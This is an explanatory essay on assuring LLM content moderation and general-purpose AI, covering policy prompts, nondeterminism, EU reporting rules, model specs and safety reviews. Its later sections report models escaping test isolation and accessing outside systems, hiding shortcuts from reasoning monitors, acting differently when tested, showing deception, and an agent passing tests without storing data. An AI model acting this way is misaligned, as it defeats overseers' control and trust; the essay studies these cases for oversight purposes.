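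The Chinese platform Xiaohongshu has tried to make policy editable without putting it in a prompt. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each post into a structured summary and looks up the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case that is similar enough to the new post counts as a vote for its own label. If none is similar enough, a person decides. A moderator can therefore trace a removal to particular precedents. In the company's own test, the system beat both prompted models and a fine-tuned one. But staff change the policy by changing the labels on cases, and a single policy revision changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in the test collection. A reader would find it hard to work out the rule from those changes.

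### How accurate the policy readers are

In 2023, GPT-4 did worse than experienced moderators but better than people with light training, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*.

Two years later, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reported a harder test, in which a model had to classify each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of texts entirely right, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because a single error makes the whole text count as wrong. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was 86% accurate on each would get only 47% of texts entirely right.

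OpenAI, which released gpt-oss-safeguard, also states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, but its report gives no figures for the gap.

The most useful evidence from a working platform concerns Bluesky. Automated software assigns some of its moderation service's labels, such as those for sexual images, while human moderators assign the label for threats. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random posts by hand and found that 2.7% broke Bluesky's policy. They then gave the posts to various models, with the published policy and the more detailed rules of Bluesky's software supplier in the prompt.

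| System | Harmful posts caught | Flagged posts that were harmful | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 12% | 100% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 | 83% | 30% | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 50% | 16% | 0.24 |

F1 combines the first two columns into one number (twice their product, divided by their sum). Gemini 3.5's F1 score was almost three times that of Bluesky's own system, but a platform might not consider it that much better. At these rates, a million posts would include 27,000 harmful ones. Gemini would catch about 15,000 more of them than Bluesky's system does, but would also wrongly flag about 15,000 harmless posts. Bluesky may have chosen to miss more harmful posts to avoid false alarms.

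The comparison is also rough. With only about 27 harmful posts in the sample, the true figure could easily be 50% or 85% rather than 67%. The researchers labelled the posts themselves, without professional moderators, and Bluesky doesn't publish the rules that its human moderators follow.

Llama Guard, a version of Llama 4 further trained to detect a fixed list of harms, did much worse than Llama 4 itself when both had Bluesky's policy in their prompts. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on a prompt to apply a policy, because a platform can supply one policy and get decisions that partly follow another, which the model learned in training.

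System One models, the type Bontrup tested for triage, can read a policy but return only a choice and a probability. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two of these, Jev and Laya, on five moderation datasets. Jev was competitive with specialised systems and matched or beat them in several settings. Its confidence was often good enough to select posts for human review, but it wasn't consistently calibrated, so a platform can't assume that decisions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Laya's confidence was less useful.

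A platform with a stable policy and plenty of good labels has little reason to replace its classifier with a language model. The case for switching is much stronger if the policy changes often or a new harm has few examples. Platforms such as Meta are moving to language models anyway, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats the retirement of Perspective API, a widely used scoring service for online comments, as part of the same shift.

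### The wording does not settle the decision

Palla and colleagues measured how much the wording of a prompt matters, using 2,115 requests that users of a music platform typed to create playlists. Moderators had labelled each request as acceptable or as breaking one of the platform's policies. The researchers wrote the same policies in several styles and gave each version to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A version with bullet points and sections did best, and a wordy one did worst.

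Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were 78.90% and 78.97% accurate, a difference of one or two requests. Yet they gave different answers to some of the same requests, and their accuracy differed from one policy category to another. As with updates to a model, overall accuracy doesn't show such changes.

Majumdar and colleagues found that newer models were more stable. Between 95% and 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when the researchers added or removed layers of policy detail. The decision on any single post is therefore unlikely to change, but on a platform with a million posts a day, a change in 4% of decisions would affect 40,000 posts a day.

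Trained classifiers have the same weakness for a different reason. Gomez, Vieira Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a toxic-language classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as an existing public model and ran them on four collections of posts. At least two versions disagreed on 34.2% of the posts.

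This figure grows with the number of versions, because one dissenter among 35 is enough to count a post as disputed. Any two versions disagreed on an average of 8.3% of posts, which is a better guide to how many decisions would change if a platform retrained its classifier once. For a typical disputed post, about 5 versions gave one answer and 30 gave the other. With a second classifier and 16 versions, 23.9% of posts were disputed, and any two versions disagreed on an average of 6.9%.

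The posts came from datasets designed to be difficult, so ordinary traffic should produce less disagreement. But the versions also disagreed on some posts that human annotators had labelled unanimously, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The rate also varied by subject. With the first classifier, about 35% of posts attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting decisions, compared with about 30% of posts attacking women or men.

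Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin, and argue that it violates the right to a decision based on rules. The analogy doesn't quite fit a deployed classifier, which gives the same post the same answer every time. The arbitrary step comes earlier, when a company picks one of many versions with no reason to prefer it. Still, a user whose post was removed because of a random seed can't find that out from the post, the policy or the classifier.

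### A written rationale may not be the cause

Unlike a classifier, a language model can generate a written explanation of its decision. For the post about the police, it might write, "The user quotes the threat in order to criticise the police, so the exception applies." Unlike the trace of a hand-coded rule, this explanation is more text from the same model and isn't guaranteed to describe the computation behind the decision. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including policy language that doesn't match the policy in the prompt.

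Majumdar and colleagues asked two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, to justify their decisions and quote the supporting parts of the policy. The models tended to cite the same rules when they agreed on a label, but their citations differed when they disagreed. For posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen labelled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers then judged which model was right, and they often disagreed with each other. Each model had given a reasonable defence of its answer, so the justifications don't help a platform decide between them.

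A reviewer can test a model's stated reason for a decision by changing the part of the policy it cites. If the model says it allowed a post because of the exception for quotations, the reviewer can delete that exception from the prompt and run the post again. If the model still allows the post, the exception probably didn't determine the original decision. The reviewer should repeat the test on many posts, because any change to the prompt's wording can alter some decisions.

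### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Lu and colleagues note that a language model given the same prompt twice can judge the same post differently, particularly if the post is borderline.

Part of the reason is deliberate randomness. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If an operator sets the *temperature* to zero, the software always takes the most probable token. The same prompt should then always produce the same text.

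In practice, a language model often gives different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

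The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 0.4 to 100 four times. If it adds them one at a time, it rounds 100.4 back to 100 at every step and ends with 100. If it first adds the four small numbers to get 1.6, it ends with 101.6, which it rounds to 102. If this sum is the model's score for "remove" and the score for "allow" is 101, the post stays up under the first order and is removed under the second.

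A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects how it divides up its long sums, so the answer to one request can depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's solution is *batch-invariant* computation, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group. With this method, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Making a model's output repeatable slows it down. A test batch with a smaller model took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the improved batch-invariant software. The slowdown has since shrunk. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of a later version at about 34%, and *CoRun* (2026) reports a different method for repeatable output that handles 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant computation. But in January 2026, *LLM-42* described repeatable output as largely confined to debugging and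 verification. A platform that buys access to a model shouldn't assume that the model's output is repeatable.

Servers often store the intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuse them for the next request that starts the same way. According to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), this reuse can also change the output, even when the server handles one request at a time. It is especially likely with moderation prompts, because thousands of them begin with the same policy text.

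These effects are tiny, so they matter only when the model is nearly undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that reasons at length before answering generates many more of these uncertain tokens, and one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

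Repeatability lets the platform reconstruct a disputed decision, provided it has kept the model, the prompt and the software. The platform can also be sure that if two prompts produce different decisions on the same post, the difference comes from the prompts. But the decisions can still be wrong. If the model wrongly removes the post about the police, a batch-invariant server will remove it every time. Small changes to a post can also still change the decision, since even an extra comma makes it a different input.

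### What platforms have to tell users in Europe

Under Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a company that hosts users' content must explain itself when it removes or demotes a post or suspends an account. The text, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, calls for a "clear and specific statement of reasons". Logora's *Statement of reasons* lists what this has to contain:

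- the decision, such as removal or reduced visibility;
- the law or the clause of the platform's terms that the post broke;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision;
- whether the platform used automated means to find the post or to decide on it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

An American lender can explain a decision by naming a factor, but a platform has to connect the facts of a post to a clause in its policy. A keyword list identifies a fact but does little to connect it to a clause, and a classifier provides neither the fact nor the connection. A language model can write a fluent explanation for every post, but the platform risks presenting it as the reason for the decision when nobody has checked that it is. A safer statement would give the clause and the relevant passage of the post, so that a reviewer could compare them, and would say that software made the decision.

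Platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) compared the database's format with ten questions that a record of a decision should answer, and found that the format fully covers four. Every entry names the platform and indicates whether the decision was automated. The format also has a required field for the facts and a separate flag for automated detection. It has no field for how to appeal, though the user may still have received that information.

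The categories are a weaker part of the record. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared them with platforms' own terms and found that the categories often overlap or fit poorly. This may be one reason platforms use catch-all categories so much, although the study's evidence comes partly from a classifier that agreed only modestly with a human annotator.

Researchers can use the database to count how often platforms report automated decisions, but not to measure how often those decisions are right. The flags don't distinguish a list of forbidden words from a language model, and the database has no entries for posts that platforms wrongly left up.

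Majumdar and colleagues' test shows that outside checks can reveal possible labelling errors. They took 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels, and judged 16% harmless. They also took 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones and judged 35% harmful. The researchers didn't need permission because Bluesky makes its posts and labels public, but on most platforms they would need it.

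### Changing one sentence of the policy

Suppose users complain that the platform removes song lyrics, and staff propose adding "Allow threats in song lyrics and fiction" to the policy on threats. Editing the prompt takes a minute. The following steps take longer, but they restore much of the assurance that staff used to have when they edited a hand-coded rule.

1. Staff write test posts and agree on the right answers before they see the model's. As in HateCheck, the posts should come in contrasting pairs, such as a violent line from a well-known song and the same line addressed to a named neighbour. Some posts should change from "remove" to "allow", and the rest should stay as they are. Staff keep the old test posts and rerun those too.

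2. They run the old prompt twice on a large sample of recent posts. Any differences come from the model or the server, not from the policy. Threats are rare, so most of the sample should consist of posts that mention violence, with some random posts added to catch surprises.

3. They run the new prompt on the same sample and list every decision that changed.

4. Moderators review the changed decisions without knowing which prompt produced which answer.

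Suppose the sample has 20,000 posts. The two runs of the old prompt differ on 30 of them, and the new prompt changes 400.

| Posts with a changed decision | Number | New decision is better | Old decision was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrics and fiction | 280 | 250 | 30 |
| Other posts | 120 | 55 | 65 |
| All | 400 | 305 | 95 |

The new sentence fixes 305 errors and introduces 95 (the negative flips discussed earlier). The 30 in the first row are real threats disguised as lyrics, and they matter more than the others. Staff could add "unless the post directs the threat at a real person" and repeat the comparison. The 120 posts in the second row are harder to deal with because the new sentence has nothing to do with them. Random variation explains perhaps 30 of these changes, and the rest probably happened because the prompt's wording changed. Staff can try two or three other phrasings of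 the same exception and keep the one that changes the fewest decisions on unrelated posts.

5. Someone with authority over the policy approves the change. Palla and colleagues recommend a "prompt genealogy", a log of every edit with the reason for it. The log should include changes of punctuation, since those can alter decisions as well. It should also record the model version, because an update to the model can change the effect of a policy that nobody has touched.

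6. After release, staff watch the appeals. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to let users complain, and they can't leave the answer to software alone. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that appeals and deliberation are part of moderation itself, because the meaning of a post depends on context and intention.

Suppose the platform removes 1,000 posts under the new policy, 100 users appeal and 40 of them win. At least 4% of the removals were wrong, but as in Michigan, the people who appeal aren't typical. To estimate the true rate, moderators have to review a random sample of all 1,000 removals.

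Appeals from authors are also almost useless for judging this edit. The edit makes the policy more lenient, so its worst mistakes are threats that stay online, and the people who posted them won't appeal. The platform has to look at reports from the people threatened and at a sample of the posts that the new sentence allowed.

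## What carries over to general-purpose AI

A moderation prompt gives a language model one job and one policy. The same model can also write software, answer medical questions or work as an *agent*, which carries out a task over many steps using files, websites and other programs. The developer has to release the model without knowing which of these jobs each customer will give it.

### Specifications written as prose

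OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each publish a document on how their models should behave whatever the task. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. A few of OpenAI's rules are fixed, developers who build on the model can change others, and users can change many defaults, such as the tone. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 bans a few things absolutely, such as helping anyone make biological weapons. Otherwise it mostly explains values and priorities and leaves the model to apply them. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but argues that they often fail in situations nobody foresaw.

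Both documents restore a readable requirement, but software doesn't execute either one directly, as it does a rule base. The companies use them largely in training, so the documents resemble the guidelines behind a trained classifier more than the policy in a moderation prompt. If OpenAI changes a sentence in the Model Spec, the models already in use don't change until the company retrains them or changes their standing instructions.

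ONCOCIN's checker listed every combination of conditions for one drug. Nobody can do that for a model spec, which has to cover all possible conversations. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) describe a partial substitute in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated requests that force a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to 12 models from four companies. The answers diverged strongly in more than 70,000 cases, and some of these cases exposed principles that contradict each other or have two reasonable readings. The method can find conflicts but can't show that none remain, since 12 models with similar training may all agree on a bad reading.

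Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured adherence more directly in *SpecEval*. They took more than 100 statements from developers' documents, generated prompts to test each one, and used the developers' own models to judge the answers of 16 models. They found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Newer models have replaced those 16, but their answers are still hard to judge. A language model's verdict on whether an answer is condescending is an opinion, whereas a tester can establish beyond dispute whether a program declines an applicant at 43.1%.

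### Testing without a known mix of uses

Passing 2,995 random tests rules out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 only for cases like those tested. For the pneumonia tool, those cases are the next pneumonia patients at that hospital, but a general-purpose model has no such population to draw random tests from.

Suppose a developer draws 2,995 requests at random from last month's traffic and the model handles all of them well. If 1 request in 100,000 describes a medical emergency, a sample of this size contains 0.03 such requests on average, so the result provides almost no evidence about emergencies, and none about uses that customers invent next month. It also doesn't show how often deliberate misuse would succeed, because people who want to misuse the model won't pick their requests at random.

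A company that uses the model for one purpose can still do the calculation. If the lender uses it to read payslips, for example, the lender can sample the payslips it receives. The developer's test results can't replace that sample, just as one hospital's sepsis threshold didn't show what another's should be.

One correct answer may also be too little evidence that a model can reliably handle the questions people ask most often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86%.

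For comparison, a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get five tries in a row right 86% of the time (0.97^5). An agent with the same error rate per step would complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 54% of the time, though it might notice and repair some of its errors. The exam's questions are not a sample of ordinary use, so 86% isn't the reliability a customer should expect. But it does show that a model can score well on single tries and still be quite inconsistent across repeated ones.

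Testing each part of an agent separately isn't enough either. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers, points out that failures often arise from how an agent's planning, memory and tools work together. The same starting point can also lead to different sequences of steps, so a tester has to decide which variations are acceptable instead of expecting one correct output.

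All this assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Boosted trees do, since they always compute the same score from the same inputs. A language model can detect signs that a request is a test and respond differently. It may then fail far less often in tests than in use, and running more of the same tests won't reveal the difference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this *evaluation awareness* may be more common than the company believes.

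Hand-written software can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when on a test bench, but researchers later found the code responsible. Nobody can yet search a large neural network for such behaviour with the same confidence.

### Limits around an agent

Enclosing a model in hard rules carries over well to large language models, even though verifiers can't prove much about their overall behaviour. If an agent has no permission to change a customer database, it can't delete a record there, whatever text the model produces. A reviewer can check the permission without understanding the model.

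Such a guarantee depends on the barrier behind it. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats the isolation as an assumption that the evaluators should have verified before the test. Like the Boston hospital's thyroid alert, the outer rules were sound as written, but they relied on a false assumption.

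OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the safeguards at each stage. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, behind several barriers. A central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

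When employees start using a model for real work, it gains access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI then relies less on isolation, which offers the firmest guarantee, and more on monitoring and on the model's *alignment*, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

### Reviews before release

OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model enters the next stage. If the evidence is inadequate, the company can stop training or withhold the release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational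 north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

Under the old US banking guidance, reviewers needed the right incentives, competence and influence. Influence is the hardest to judge from outside. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site, quotes the committee's chair as testifying that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. That is more influence than the Michigan attorney had. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company has since been revising the framework.

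Anthropic's August 2026 report on its models' risks resembles an assurance case. It uses eight numbered claims, several with supporting claims, to argue that harm from misaligned models is unlikely. The claims' headings use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" instead of numerical limits. The assurance case for the pneumonia tool had a limit of 1%, and following 299 patients at home could support it. Nobody has a comparable experiment for the claim that a model has no severe misalignment its developer has missed.

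Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

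Their reason affects how long the approval can last. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the evidence for that may not apply to a more capable version. Evidence about safeguards could have carried over, at least in part, as the asthma constraint did when the hospital retrained its tool. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

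Outsiders can't fully verify the evaluators' work. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take those conclusions partly on trust, as a hospital does when it buys a model without seeing its training data.

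Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that the evaluator METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR, for a similar pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

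### A release that failed its tests

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

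OpenAI had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, but this time it stopped a planned product because of a test result. This shows that the company will sometimes act on such a result, but not how many faults its tests miss.

Comparing versions is also harder for general-purpose models. To count negative flips, a tester needs cases with known right answers, but a request to plan a project or advise on a quarrel has many acceptable answers. An agent's behaviour can also change without a new version, because its memory fills up and the tools and websites it uses change. Researchers have paid little attention to how long evidence about an agent stays valid. Mirto and colleagues classed only 14 of 262 papers as mainly about this question, and 105 as mainly about behaviour.

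### Watching millions of transcripts

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a developer can monitor that text for signs of trouble. This monitoring can become misleading, as it did in a training run that Google described in October 2026. Google had penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall didn't prove that the model took fewer. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

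A bank that counts only the payments it has investigated has a similar problem. But for Google's model, training itself had changed what was visible to the monitor.

Other monitoring tracks models' behaviour. Anthropic used an AI-run search to scan about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for unauthorised access to outside systems, and found three incidents. In each, a Claude model had internet access by mistake, although its instructions described a simulation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, while gathering material for METR.

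Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The second stage can find only what the first one flags. Reviewing random samples of the rest, as a bank can do to look for missed fraud, works poorly for very rare events. To rule out a rate of even one missed incident per million transcripts, Anthropic would need to review about 3 million unflagged transcripts without finding any incidents. Up to 472 incidents could still remain among the unflagged transcripts it hadn't reviewed.

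The speed of the response matters as well as the coverage of the monitoring. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research agents gained limited internet access. Monitoring software detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Continuous monitoring also costs money because it needs extra computing, which Constantin puts at about 20%.

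### Software that an AI writes

A developer can avoid some of these problems by having a general-purpose model write ordinary software instead of making the decisions itself. The lender could ask a language model to judge every application, or ask it once to write a program that applies the one-sentence policy. With the program, the lender would have a rule base again and could check it with the old methods.

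The old weaknesses also return. If the model treats a payment three days late as missed without flagging it, the program can still pass tests of all eight combinations, because those tests use inputs already set to yes or no.

Krentsel and colleagues describe two gaps that no test or proof of the code can close. The written requirements may differ from what people want, and the assumed conditions may differ from those in the real world. In one example, an agent had to speed up a program that stores data. It produced a version that was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but didn't store the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated them on request. The written requirements didn't say that the program must store what users give it.

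Adding more AI reviewers may catch ordinary bugs, but if they all work from the same incomplete requirements and unrealistic test data, they can all approve the same wrong program.

Inspection is also a weaker safeguard when there is too much to inspect. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. In the paper's own case, agents wrote a scheduling, payroll and notes system for a healthcare practice, and the woman in charge had no formal training in software engineering.

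She approved each plan, tried each change in a private copy of the system and decided what went live. The agents had no access to real patient data. Separate agents reviewed the code without seeing the conversation that had produced it. However, they came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors.

She could judge a web page by trying it, but had to rely on other software to know whether a backup worked. Several of the serious failures were in those hidden parts:

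- Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- One audit stopped running without raising an error.
- Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result. Suppose 150 of 200 checks report back and 147 of them pass. The report would show 98%, although only 73.5% of the checks are known to have passed.
- A monitor mistook a long but legitimate job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work.

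The project responded partly by testing its own checks. The operator had agents recreate known faults and confirm that the right check failed, much as Preece and colleagues had planted faults in the satellite program. Ferris and Bonilla also compared the checks with outside security guidance that nobody had used to build them. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items. This is one project, so it can't show how often such failures happen, and its operator helped design the controls she later described. It does show that a passing check can be as misleading as a faulty program.

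### Proof or supervision

Some researchers want far more of this assurance to come from proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification. Such a proof doesn't depend on whether the AI behaves differently in tests than in use. And as agents make code and proofs easier to write, the effort of maintaining a large rule base such as XCON's becomes a weaker objection.

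Others hold that open-ended tasks can't be specified this way. Krentsel and colleagues accept that a proof can settle a bounded question, such as whether an 8-bit adder gives the right sum for all 65,536 pairs of inputs, but the proof doesn't cover heat or power use unless someone adds them to the specification. They argue that for software in a changing world, nobody can certify that the list of requirements and assumptions is complete, so people have to release the software gradually, watch it and revise the list. Shaw also favours graded confidence over a single verdict of "correct". She suggests recording each property of a system with its value, how far to trust that value and where it came from, so that people don't treat a measured delay and an expert's guess as equal evidence.

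The two positions differ mainly over how many tasks have clear limits. A spending cap, a permission or a dose limit can be written in code that people can check. Helping someone write a difficult letter has no limits that can be coded this way, so the evidence has to come from samples of real use and from people who can step in. The hard cases fall between these two kinds of task. For example, a lender could have an agent turn every known fraud pattern into readable rules, but those rules would still miss new patterns.

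### Evidence and analogy

Some of these lessons come from measured failures in lending, fraud detection, medicine and moderation. Others only look plausible because the situations seem alike.

| Lesson for general-purpose AI | Support from the four fields and public benefits | What is still analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system where people will use it | Strong: Epic's first sepsis model did much worse in outside tests than in Epic's own | Whether anyone can do this for uses that keep changing |
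| Compare versions case by case | Strong for tasks with right answers: updates broke many correct answers even when accuracy rose | How to count new errors in open-ended work |
| Don't rely on a person's approval alone | Moderate: Michigan reversed 44% of the fraud findings that investigators had handled | Whether people do better or worse when they approve an agent's actions |
| Give reviewers the power to stop a release | Weak: one ignored attorney in Michigan | Whether the same arrangement works inside an AI company |
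| Require a safety case | None on whether it prevents harm | Nearly all of it |
| Place outside supervisors in the company | None: the new banking guidance gives no figures on the faulty models that reviews caught | Nearly all of it |

Evaluation awareness has no real precedent in these fields. Thieves and spammers adapted to the models, but the models did not change their behavior when they were being tested.
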